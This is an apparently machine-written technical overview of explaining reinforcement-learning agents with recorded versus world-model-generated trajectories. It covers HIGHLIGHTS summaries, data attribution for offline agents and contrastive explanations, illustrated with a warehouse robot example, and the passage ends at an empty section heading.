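# Recorded and Model-Generated Trajectories for Explaining Agent Behaviour

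## Agents, trajectories and the two sources of examples

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it learns to behave in ways that earn more reward. The learned behaviour is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, and people can't understand it just by reading those weights. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such behaviour understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from this field.

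Many explanations in this field are examples that show what the agent does in a particular situation. An example can be a recorded run, or it can come from a learned model of the agent's surroundings, a network trained to predict what happens next, with the agent acting inside the predictions. Recorded runs really happened, but they may not include the situation a user is asking about. A learned model can produce almost any situation, but some of its examples are impossible or show the agent doing something it would never do.

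### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of *states*, where a state is everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next, and a set of *actions*. A *transition function* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent receives a *reward* $r$ after each step. Its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is the resulting sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$, with rewards included when needed.

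Real agents often see only part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so a door may look the same from several places. The policy then depends on the history of the agent's observations and actions, which replaces $s$ in the definitions.

One more quantity comes up constantly. The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

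$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Explanation methods use $Q$ because the difference between its values for the best and worst actions in a state measures how much the choice of action matters there. However, the $Q$ they use is normally a learned estimate and can be wrong.

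### A warehouse robot

In this invented example, a warehouse robot carries goods to a packing station. At one junction it must choose between a short aisle, which takes 40 seconds, and a long aisle, which takes 60. It loses one point of reward per second. Each run has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance that a pallet blocks the short aisle, and the pallet is visible to the robot's camera from the junction. The operator has recorded 500 runs, all produced by the robot's current policy. When the short aisle is clear, the robot takes it 90% of the time and takes the long aisle the other 10%, because training left some randomness in the policy.

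With no discounting, $Q(\text{clear}, \text{short}) = -40$ and $Q(\text{clear}, \text{long}) = -60$. Suppose that a robot which enters the blocked aisle drives for 20 seconds, meets the pallet, backs out for another 20 and then takes the long aisle. Then $Q(\text{blocked}, \text{short}) = -100$, while $Q(\text{blocked}, \text{long})$ is still $-60$, so the long aisle is the better choice. Whether the robot takes it depends on $\pi(a \mid \text{blocked})$, and a robot that has hardly ever seen a pallet may well drive into the blocked aisle.

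### The probability of a trajectory

To get the probability of a whole trajectory, multiply along it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from stored data, gives the product in this form, apart from small differences of notation:

$$p_{\pi}(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p_0(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$. *Reinforcement Learning* adds a factor for the reward at each step, which can be omitted when the state and action determine the reward. If the warehouse robot's movements never go wrong, a run that starts with a clear aisle and goes straight through it has probability $0.999 \times 0.9 \approx 0.899$. A run in which the robot meets a pallet and enters the short aisle anyway has probability $0.001 \times \pi(\text{short} \mid \text{blocked})$, which is at most one in 1,000 whatever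 the policy.

The policy terms describe the agent, and all the other terms describe the world. A user who wants an explanation of the agent wants to understand $\pi$, but the world's terms determine the states in which anyone can observe $\pi$.

A learned transition model, also called a *world model*, replaces $p$ with an approximation $\hat{p}$ and leaves the policy alone:

$$\hat{p}_{\pi}(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; \hat{p}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

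*Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2020) describes this substitution, in which the policy is kept and the next state is drawn from $\hat{p}$ and fed back in. *World Models via Policy-Guided Trajectory Diffusion* (Rigter, Yamada and Posner, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which samples an action from the policy, then a reward and a next state from the model, and repeats. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) gives the same kind of product for its "imaginary trajectories", with a reward term that the model also has to learn.

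The start state can also be chosen. Acharya and colleagues list three ways to do this: at random, by hand, or from a real observation. Most of the appeal of generated examples is that setting the start state by hand removes $p_0$ from the product, so a blocked aisle is as easy to get as a clear one.

If both products use the same start distribution, dividing one by the other cancels every policy term:

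$$\frac{\hat{p}_{\pi}(\tau)}{p_{\pi}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\hat{p}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

For any trajectory that can really occur, the difference therefore comes entirely from the mismatch between the learned and the true environment. The agent's behaviour in a generated trajectory may not be genuine even though its policy is, because the policy responds to whatever state it receives. Suppose a model trained only on clear aisles predicts that the robot passes through the pallet. The true probability of that step is zero, so the ratio is undefined, and everything the robot does afterwards is a response to a situation that cannot arise.

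"The same policy" can also refer to a planning procedure rather than a fixed table of choices. The agent in Acharya and colleagues' experiment chooses its actions by planning ahead with the learned model, so the same network is part of the agent and also simulates the environment in the imagined runs.

A recorded trajectory is a sample from $p_{\pi}$ only if the current policy produced it, and training logs come largely from earlier versions of the agent. In *Know your Trajectory*, F, Jay and colleagues (2025) deliberately collected trajectories throughout training to include both good and bad behaviour. The transitions in such a log are real, but an earlier policy may have chosen the actions. In a generated trajectory, the current policy chooses the actions, but the model only approximates the environment's transitions.

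### Four questions a user may ask

People want different things from an explanation. *Questioning the AI* (2020) sorted users' questions about machine-learning products into nine categories, including how the system works, why it gave this output, why not another, what if the input changed, and what data it learned from. The study then presented the list to 20 design practitioners at IBM. It covered AI products in general, but its categories adapt easily to agents that act over many steps. For such agents, four questions need to be kept separate because they require different evidence.

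*What does the agent usually do?* This question concerns frequencies under $p_{\pi}$ and can be answered from a fair sample of runs. The warehouse operator can look at the 500 recorded runs and see that the agent took the short aisle in about 450 of them. Saulières counts 13 works that summarise a policy by showing the user a few sequences from the agent's interaction with its environment. Sequences picked because they are striking are not a fair sample, so they are weaker evidence of what the agent usually does.

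A user who asks *why did it do this?* has one decision in mind and, often, an alternative. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) phrases the question as "Why p rather than q?", where p happened and q is what the user expected. A recording of that moment contains only p, so someone has to produce q. A video of the slower trip down the long aisle shows that the short one was the better choice, but not that the robot chose it for that reason, since the robot might have learned to follow a painted line. An explanation is *faithful* when it matches what actually drives the behaviour, and one that shows the consequences accurately can still fail to do that.

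A user may also want to predict what an agent would do in a new situation, meaning a state that its ordinary runs seldom or never reach. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that always starts in the top-left room of a small grid world and walks to the goal by nearly the same path each time. It never enters the top-right room, so no selection from its runs can show how it behaves there. The pallet poses a milder version of this problem because it does appear occasionally.

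Some explanations trace an agent's decision back to the training experience that produced it. *TREX* (2026) describes a method that trains smaller policies with particular trajectories removed from the training data and attributes the change in behaviour to the missing trajectories. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) applies data attribution to agents that are still learning from live interaction. A trajectory generated after training ends cannot be part of such an explanation, because the agent never learned from it. Some agents, however, do learn from generated trajectories. Güzel and colleagues trained theirs entirely inside a world model, so its training history consists of imagined runs.

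### Three sources of examples

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) gives a short loop for producing a trajectory. The loop resets the environment, then repeatedly samples an action from the policy, passes it to the environment, and receives the next state and reward until the run ends. Every kind of example discussed so far comes from this loop.

A *recorded trajectory* is the saved output of a past run of the loop. A *simulator rollout* is the output of a new run in the agent's true environment or an exact simulator of it, possibly after someone steers the agent to a chosen state or forces an action on it. A *generated trajectory* comes from a run in which a learned model replaces the environment and predicts each next state. In the warehouse, the operator could get a recorded trajectory by looking up run 212, a simulator rollout by putting a pallet in the aisle tonight and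 letting the robot drive, or a generated trajectory by training a network on the 500 runs and using it to predict a new one.

Simulator rollouts and generated trajectories are easy to confuse because both are new, both can start wherever the user likes, and authors use words such as "counterfactual" and "rollout" for either. But a simulator rollout uses the true $p$ rather than a learned transition model, so every step follows the environment's rules. Several studies that appear to test generated examples against real ones use no learned transition model.

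"Counterfactual trajectories", as used by Frost and colleagues, is the term most likely to mislead, because these trajectories were recorded in the real grid world. The researchers paused the agent at a random point in a run, used a separate exploration policy to move it to an unusual state, then returned control to the agent. They stress that every state is reachable because valid actions led to it. Their user study compared videos of these trajectories with videos of ordinary runs from the same environment, so it tested which states to show people. The transitions were correct in both sets of videos.

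In a simulated highway, Amitai and colleagues forced the driving agent to take its second-best action at each state, let it follow its policy for a few more steps, then reloaded the simulator and continued the original run. F and colleagues did something similar in two standard control tasks, Acrobot and LunarLander. They forbade the action the agent took, made it take another, and let the policy continue. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) search for changed action sequences that would have avoided a failure such as a car crash. They are the most explicit about assuming access to the environment. They note that a model built from simulations or stored data could approximate it, and leave the case of stored data to future work.

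Fewer studies use a learned model in the explanation itself. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to run backwards and generate an image of what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose the action the user wanted. All 70 participants in their study saw a video of the agent and four snapshots from its run, and 37 of them also saw the generated images. This design can measure what generated images add to a recording, but not whether they could replace one. Acharya and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison because they fitted the same kind of explanatory model separately to real and imagined trajectories.

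A good result for simulator rollouts is therefore evidence for showing people more varied situations, but it does not establish whether a learned $\hat{p}$ would have been accurate enough to provide them. An explainer has little need of a learned model where an exact simulator exists, as it does for most of the games and grid worlds in this literature. Explainers need one in settings that nobody can rerun at will, such as a hospital or a public road. Engineers sometimes build simulators by hand for such settings, but these simulators are usually only approximate, so their rollouts need the same scrutiny as a learned model's predictions.

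## Explaining with recorded trajectories

A warehouse operator with 500 recorded runs might watch a few of them to learn what the robot usually does, or how it acts when a mistake would have serious consequences. The operator might also want to know which past experience led the robot to behave this way. That requires the training log, because the finished policy produced all 500 runs and none of them were used to train it.

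To show that a run in that log caused the robot's choice, someone has to show that the robot would have chosen differently without that run. Finding the run that looks most like the present one is not enough. Suppose the robot enters the short aisle, and a search finds a training run in which an earlier version did the same thing at the same junction. That run may have had no effect on the policy. The robot may have learned to prefer short routes from a hundred runs in other parts of the building.

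### Picking out the moments that matter

Whole runs take a long time to watch and are mostly uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe an algorithm that cuts them down to a few short clips around the states where the agent's choice matters most. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and worst action values there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

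At the warehouse junction with a clear aisle, the two action values are −40 and −60, so $I(\text{clear}) = 20$. With a pallet in the aisle, they are −100 and −60, so $I(\text{blocked}) = 40$. If a pallet appears in any run, the algorithm will rank that moment above all the ordinary trips past the same junction. Amir and Amir make the same contrast with a car, where missing a turn in a city adds little time if the next turn is nearly as good, but missing a motorway exit can add a lot.

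The algorithm computes $I(s)$ at every step and keeps the highest-scoring states. In their experiments, Amir and Amir kept five and showed each in a clip of 40 consecutive states, ten of them after the important one, so that viewers could see what led up to the decision and what followed. A minimum gap between clips prevented overlap. They drew the clips from 50 fresh simulator runs, but they note that the algorithm would also work offline, so it could be used on an archive.

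The most important states in a task often look alike, so a summary can show nearly the same scene several times. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

The score depends on the agent's own value estimates, which can be wrong in situations the agent has little experience of. A robot that has rarely encountered a pallet may estimate −40 for the short aisle whether or not something blocks it. The gap is then 20 in both the blocked and clear states, so the algorithm does not favour the blocked one.

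Very bad actions that the agent would never take also distort the score. Suppose the robot could drive into the shelving and lose 500 points. The gap becomes 460 at the clear junction and 440 at the blocked one, so the order of importance reverses, although the robot's real choice hasn't changed. Amir and Amir warn that the measure may not make sense when agents have many actions to choose from.

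The HIGHLIGHTS study tested its summaries on people, using three agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with randomly chosen clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-episode agent with the 2,000-episode one.

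In a second experiment with 48 participants, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips across all three pairs. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did even better on the hardest pair, the two weaker agents. People's confidence poorly predicted their accuracy in both experiments. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

Random clips come closest to a fair sample of behaviour in these experiments, because they are more likely to show states the agent visits often. The results therefore favour showing important moments over typical ones when people need to judge which agent is more competent. The experiments didn't test whether people understood why an agent acted as it did. Participants also relied on single events, such as one clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent. Amir and Amir conclude that a summary should tell viewers how likely each state is. For example, a clip of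 the warehouse robot meeting a pallet would need a caption such as "This happens about once in 1,000 runs."

### Ranking complete runs

HIGHLIGHTS scores one state at a time, so a run can contain many high-scoring states and still get nowhere. F and colleagues score the whole run instead. They multiply the gap at each step by a second term and average the result over the run:

$$I_{\tau} = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^{\pi}(s,a') - \min_{a'} Q^{\pi}(s,a')\Big]\times R(s,a)$$

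They tried several versions of $R$, including one that measures how decisively the policy prefers one action, and settled on V-Goal, which is intended to measure how close the agent is to its goal. V-Goal is $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$, where $V(s)$ is the total reward the agent expects from state $s$ onwards and $s_{\text{final}}$ is the goal state.

F and colleagues ranked runs from two control tasks. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part arm up to a target height in as few steps as possible. In LunarLander, it has to land a spacecraft within 1,000 steps. The table gives averages for the five highest-ranked runs under each score.

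| Score | Acrobot: steps | LunarLander: reward | LunarLander: steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 70.0 | 116.9 | 1,000 |
| Gap × decisiveness of the policy | 73.2 | 121.3 | 871 |
| Gap × advantage over the average action | 70.0 | 188.1 | 433 |
| Gap × V-Goal | 68.8 | 207.1 | 319 |

The Acrobot difference is little more than one step, averaged over five runs, so it is weak evidence for any conclusion. The LunarLander difference is large. The five runs ranked highest by the gap alone all lasted until the time limit. The V-Goal runs earned nearly twice the reward, and most were much shorter.

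Oddly, in tasks where every reward is a penalty, the formula's weight grows with distance from the goal. At the clear warehouse junction, the robot's expected return is $0.9 \times (-40) + 0.1 \times (-60) = -42$ points, and one second from the packing station it is −1. The formula divides both by the same final value and drops the sign, so the weight is 42 times larger at the junction. Acrobot is also such a task, with a penalty of one point per step.

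Whichever term it uses, the ranking is a way to find an agent's best runs. F and colleagues picked the run with the best outcome among those ranked highest in their mixed training logs. Five good landings show that the agent managed to land at some stage, but a user who sees only those won't know how often it crashed. F and colleagues found that most runs of a fully trained agent were of nearly the same quality, so ranking them offered less insight.

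They also took the best run under each score and forced the agent to deviate from it at each step. In Acrobot, every deviation from the V-Goal run took longer, while some deviations from the gap-only run were quicker. They count this against the gap-only score because it picked a run that is hard to defend as the best option. That is fair if the aim is to justify the agent's behaviour, but a user looking for the agent's weaknesses would learn more from the run with quicker alternatives.

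### Tracing a decision to the training data

None of these scores relates to the data the agent learned from. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, were the first to apply data attribution, which traces a model's output to its training examples, to reinforcement learning. They studied *offline* agents, which learn from a fixed set of stored trajectories without acting in the environment. This makes the causal question well defined, because the agent's choices can't alter the training set.

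Ideally, Deshmukh and colleagues would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence from training changes the agent's action in the state of interest. But even 60 trajectories have more than $10^{18}$ subsets, and testing each one would require training a new agent. They therefore use a five-step method that groups the trajectories and removes one group at a time.

1. They encode each trajectory. A neural network that reads sequences takes in the observations, actions and rewards, and the average of its outputs becomes a list of numbers $t_i$ that represents the trajectory.
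2. They cluster these lists with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself. Trajectories in a cluster should show similar behaviour, such as falling into lava.
3. They embed the data, which means reducing a whole set of trajectories to a single list $\bar d$. They add up the $t_i$, divide by a constant, and apply a softmax, a function that turns the entries into positive numbers that sum to one. They do this once for the full data and once for the data without each cluster $j$, which gives $\bar d_j$.
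4. They retrain the agent without each cluster, keeping the algorithm, the initial weights and all other settings the same. Ten clusters produce ten extra policies $\pi_j$.
5. They attribute the decision. In state $s$, they find the policies whose actions differ most from the original agent's action. If several tie, they choose the one whose data embedding $\bar d_j$ is closest to $\bar d$, on the grounds that it represents the smallest change to the data. The cluster missing from that policy's training gets the credit.

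In symbols, with $W$ for the distance between embeddings:

$$K = \arg\max_j\; \text{dist}\big(\pi(s), \pi_j(s)\big), \qquad c(s) = \arg\min_{j \in K}\; W(\bar d, \bar d_j)$$

Deshmukh and colleagues applied this to 60 trajectories from a small grid world, 717 from the submarine game Seaquest, and 1,000 from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Before clustering, they cut the Seaquest trajectories into 30-step pieces and the HalfCheetah trajectories into 25-step pieces. They obtained 10 clusters for the grid world, 8 for Seaquest, and 10 for HalfCheetah.

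Attribution can differ from a search for similar runs. In one grid-world example, the agent goes right in a certain cell, and the method attributes this to three trajectories, including one that stays far from that cell and that a search by location would have missed.

However, similarity also affects which trajectories the user sees. The retraining step tests only whole clusters, and Deshmukh and colleagues then choose the three trajectories from the credited cluster that best match the present situation. Removing just one of those three might not change the agent's behaviour.

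### What happened when they removed a cluster

The results are clearest in the grid-world, where removing a cluster changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of cases, depending on the cluster. Three of the ten clusters received all the credit. Deshmukh and colleagues report that the influential clusters contained information about reaching goals and avoiding lava.

In Seaquest, about 90% of actions changed no matter which cluster was removed, so a changed action is weak evidence of that particular cluster's influence. Many of the new actions may also have been nearly as good as the old ones. By the original agent's estimates, they were worth 1.5 to 1.9 points less on average, compared with about 86 points expected from the start of the game. Removing random sets of trajectories of the same size as each cluster, and counting how many actions change, would help separate a cluster's effect from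 the general instability of retraining.

Because so many actions change, the tie-break in the last step may largely determine which clusters get credit. The five clusters with the most credit in Seaquest are also the five whose removal alters the data embedding least, in the same order apart from one tie. Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the Seaquest analysis with a second learning algorithm and found the same two clusters with the most credit, which they present as a sign that the method is reliable. But the data embeddings depend only on the trajectories, so the tie-break would favour the same clusters under any learning algorithm. The published shares of changed actions are also identical to four decimal places for the two algorithms, which is very unlikely for separately trained policies and is probably a copying error.

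Deshmukh and colleagues also compared how much reward each policy expected from the starting state. They state that the original policy's estimate matched or exceeded the others in all three environments because it had learned from every behaviour. Their figures for Seaquest and HalfCheetah contradict this. In Seaquest, the estimate rose from 86.0 to 87.3 without one cluster and to 89.2 without another. These were the two clusters that the method credited most often, with 31% and 26% of decisions. In HalfCheetah, removing any of three clusters raised the estimate.

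A higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean a better agent. The cluster whose removal raised the estimate to 87.3 contains scenes of the submarine blowing up, and an agent trained on fewer such scenes may simply predict better outcomes. With the second learning algorithm, every removal lowered the Seaquest estimate. Removing another cluster cut the original algorithm's estimate from 86.0 to 3.0, so that estimate clearly depended on some of the data.

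### Do people recognise the causes?

Deshmukh and colleagues showed ten people who knew the grid world a decision by the agent and several trajectories, and asked which trajectory best explained the decision. In 70% of cases, participants picked a trajectory that the method had credited. In the published example, two of the four trajectories were credited, so guessing would succeed about half the time. In a second task, participants selected every trajectory they thought relevant. Nine of the ten chose one of the credited trajectories, but the other credited trajectory was chosen about as often as a random one.

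These tasks measure whether the attributions agree with people's intuitions. People could find a correct attribution surprising, or find a wrong one convincing because the trajectory passes through the right cell. Almost any score would have supported the method as Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the results, because they take the 70% as good alignment between people and the method and the other 30% as evidence that people need such tools.

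Two teams tried to reproduce the work. In *"Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories": A Reproducibility Study*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) found partial support for the claims that training on fewer trajectories lowers the initial value estimate, that trajectories in a cluster share a behaviour, and that distant trajectories influence decisions. They judged the evidence too limited to support the claim that people can identify the trajectories behind a decision.

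Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) were more positive in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They had the original code only for the grid world and wrote their own for the other two environments. Their results affirmed the method's effectiveness, including with other ways of clustering. But their larger human study suggested that people find the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments, where users need them most.

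### Segments, copies and gradients

Later work changes different parts of this procedure. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long trajectory often mixes several behaviours, so crediting the whole trajectory tells the user little. They train a network to encode stretches of states and actions with a small set of codes, then group codes that often follow one another or have similar representations. Each group counts as a behaviour. In Seaquest, this produced ten groups, with labels such as "moving left", "filling oxygen" and "agent killed".

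Rishav and colleagues explain an action by training a separate imitator on the segments of each behaviour and crediting the behaviour whose imitator comes closest to the agent's action. This gives users shorter and clearer examples but omits the causal test of retraining the agent without the behaviour. If the submarine moves left and the method credits "moving left", the user learns only what the action resembles. Rishav and colleagues describe the attributions as highly accurate but support this with examples rather than accuracy figures. They also tuned the clustering to produce groups that people could interpret, but say that some remain hard to interpret.

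*TREX* also uses retraining, but on different data. It applies to agents that balance two goals, such as speed and low energy use, according to a preference the user sets. The method records 25 new runs of the trained agent for each preference, cuts the runs into 20-step segments and clusters the segments. It then trains smaller copies of the agent, one on all the segments and each of the others with a different cluster left out. It compares the rewards these copies actually earn, which avoids the problem with value estimates.

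The clearest result comes from HalfCheetah with equal weight on both goals. Removing a cluster of short, slow hops raised the copy's speed score from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered its energy-saving score from 2,129 to 1,813. Removing a cluster of long strides had the opposite effect. The paper's discussion section reverses the first result, but the scores are unambiguous. When the user favoured speed three to one, removing any of six clusters changed either score by less than 5%.

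The experiment shows which of the agent's behaviours a copy must be trained on to strike the same balance. It can't show what taught the original agent to hop, because that agent never trained on these new runs. The copies are also imperfect. In one test with a swimming robot, the copy trained on all the segments scored 36% higher than the original on the first objective.

Most reinforcement-learning agents learn *online*, from data they collect as they go, and this breaks the assumption of a fixed training set. If someone deletes an early run, the agent learns something slightly different, acts differently, and collects different data from then on. *A Snapshot of Influence* avoids the problem by looking at one round of training at a time, in which the agent collects a batch of records and then updates its policy on them. Each record is a single step rather than a whole trajectory. Its influence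 score is

$$I_i = \sum_{j}\big\langle \nabla_{\theta} f(\theta_j),\; \nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\theta_j, z_i)\big\rangle$$

where $\theta_j$ are the network's weights at update $j$ and the sum covers the updates that used record $z_i$. $\mathcal{L}$ is the objective that training increases, and $f$ is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of braking in a certain state. The score is positive when learning from the record pushes the weights in a direction that also increases $f$.

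The method produced some of the best evidence that similarity and influence are different. In a simulated highway, the researchers tracked which records led a car to learn to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, a record's influence depended mostly on whether slowing down had turned out better than the agent expected, and was largely unrelated to how similar its situation was to the one in question. Later, the most influential records did come from similar situations. By the end, most influence scores were close to zero and mainly noise. Searching for similar records would therefore have found the influential ones reasonably well in the middle of training but poorly at the start.

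The researchers also tested their scores by deleting the records with negative scores, using overall reward as $f$, and repeating the same round of training. The agent's performance improved. When they filtered records this way throughout training, agents in the standard test environments needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. This is evidence that the scores show which records help or harm learning within a round. It doesn't show what the finished agent would have done without a given experience, and the paper lists the lack of a clear counterfactual interpretation as a limitation.

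### What a single record proves

Suppose a log shows that a warehouse robot drove into a blocked aisle. If the log is accurate, the event happened, and the system in control at the time was capable of it. That system may have included more than the policy. For example, *TREX* recorded runs in which the agent was made to act at random 5% of the time, or about 25 steps in a 500-step run. Unless a log marks such steps, a viewer can't tell a random action from one the policy chose.

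The recording also does not show why the robot behaved this way. The robot may have failed to notice the pallet, or noticed it and expected to get through. A single run cannot show how typical the behaviour is either. The operator would need to know how many runs had a pallet in the aisle and what the robot did in each, and an archive of 500 runs may well contain no other run with a pallet there.

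If engineers have updated the robot since run 212, the recording shows how an older policy behaved. They can still feed the recorded camera image to the new policy and see how likely it is to enter the short aisle. But if the new policy prefers the long aisle, the recording doesn't show the trip that would follow.

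## Explaining with trajectories from a learned model

A learned transition model can generate the trip missing from run 212. The operator trains a network on the 500 recorded runs, gives it the camera image of the blocked junction, and lets the updated policy choose an aisle. If the policy picks the long aisle, the network predicts the rest of the journey based on about 50 recorded trips down that aisle. If the policy picks the short aisle, the network has to predict an encounter with a pallet, which may appear only once in its training data.

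Saulières counts only six works that compare an agent's run with an altered one, and five that justify an action by showing the states and actions expected to follow it. Some of these works use the real environment instead of a learned model. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning have so far been applied only in simplified settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games.

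### From recorded transitions to a new trajectory

The explainer first needs a network trained on recorded transitions $(s, a, s')$. Training typically maximises $\sum \log \hat{p}(s' \mid s, a)$, so the network learns to give high probability to the next states that occurred. The explainer then chooses a start state and generates a run by repeatedly choosing an action with the policy and sampling the next state from the model's output probabilities. The explainer can show the user a single run directly, or generate many runs and summarise them.

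Camera images are hard to predict pixel by pixel, so many models compress each image into a short list of numbers. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* describes a loop in which an encoder compresses the starting image, the model predicts one compressed state after another, and a decoder turns the results back into pictures. Acharya and colleagues had an easier job because their agent moves on a small grid. Their network takes the agent's position and action, along with the position of an adversary that chases it, and outputs a probability for each square that either could occupy next.

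The choice of start state depends on the question. Random start states produce runs from a wide range of situations, although Acharya and colleagues point out that the model's quality limits how useful these runs are. Many runs from a single state show the different things that could follow from it.

The environment determines when a real run ends, but the end of a generated run has to be predicted. Acharya and colleagues end a generated run when the predicted positions show that the agent has reached the goal or been caught by the adversary, or when time runs out. In *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), where an agent plays a shooting game, the network also predicts whether the player dies in the next frame.

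Some explainers always take the most likely next state instead of sampling one at random. This produces a single trajectory, which can leave out rare events that the user needs to see. For example, a warehouse rollout that starts at the depot and always takes the most likely next state never includes a pallet. With random sampling, and a model that had learned the right frequency, the operator would need about 1,000 rollouts to expect to see one.

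### Comparing the agent's course with the user's

The trained model is separate from the policy, so the operator can run different policies through it and compare the results. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) uses this to answer "why p rather than q?" questions. In its example, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why the agent goes up and then right instead of right to the wall and then up. The agent's course is called the *fact*, and the user's alternative is called the *foil*.

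A user's question rarely specifies an action for every state, so the method has to turn it into a complete policy. Van der Waa and colleagues do this by adding a bonus $Q_I$ to the agent's learned action values $Q_t$:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The agent then chooses actions in its usual way, but from $Q_f$. At the clear warehouse junction, the short aisle is worth −40 and the long one −60. If a user asks why the robot doesn't take the long aisle, a bonus of 21 raises that option to −39, and the robot now prefers it. The bonus carries a weight that fades with distance from the state the user asked about:

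$$w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the bonus fades. At a distance of $3\sigma$, the weight is about 0.0001, so the agent behaves normally again. The foil therefore shows what the agent would do if it followed the user's suggestion for a while and then carried on as usual.

The published formula for the bonus doesn't reliably achieve this. It subtracts the immediate reward of the agent's action from that of the user's action and multiplies the difference by the weight. The bonus is negative when the user's action has the lower immediate reward, which pushes the agent away from the foil, and zero when the two rewards are equal. The warehouse robot loses one point per second in either aisle, so if it chooses an action every second, the formula gives no bonus and the robot keeps taking the short aisle. A bonus slightly larger than the gap in action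 values, as in the warehouse example, avoids both problems.

The method then simulates both policies from the same state with the same transition model. If the environment's own transition function isn't available, van der Waa and colleagues suggest training a separate model to replace it. Classifiers then translate the simulated states and actions into terms such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest", and mark outcomes as good or bad. The explanation includes only the consequences that appear on the agent's path and not on the user's. For example, both warehouse routes end at the packing station, so the operator would hear only about the difference in time.

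Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of prepared examples of such explanations and asked them to pick the one they found more helpful. Participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The study measured only these preferences. It didn't test whether participants could predict the agent's behaviour or whether a learned model could produce accurate explanations.

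Contrastive explanations may not be the easiest to understand. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared explanations that describe a policy completely with ones that describe only how it differs from a policy the user already knows. The complete explanations generally worked better when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. A contrastive explanation is short because it leaves out what the two policies share, but the reader then has to keep the other policy in mind.

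The comparison can also come out backwards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model and the true environment *exploitable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{p}(\pi) > J_{p}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{p}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{p}}(\pi)$$

$J$ is a policy's expected total reward under either the true transitions $p$ or the learned transitions $\hat{p}$. The paper considers all policies, including those that change over time. It proves that at least one such reversed pair must exist unless the model and the environment rank all policies the same way, or all policies have the same $J$ under one of the two. A user who asks about a reversed pair will be told that the worse policy is better. The theorem does not establish how common these pairs are or whether anyone would ask about them.

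Even with a perfect model, the two rollouts are forecasts from a similar starting point. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes such forecasts from what would have happened in the same episode with the same random events.

### The agent's own model and a separate one

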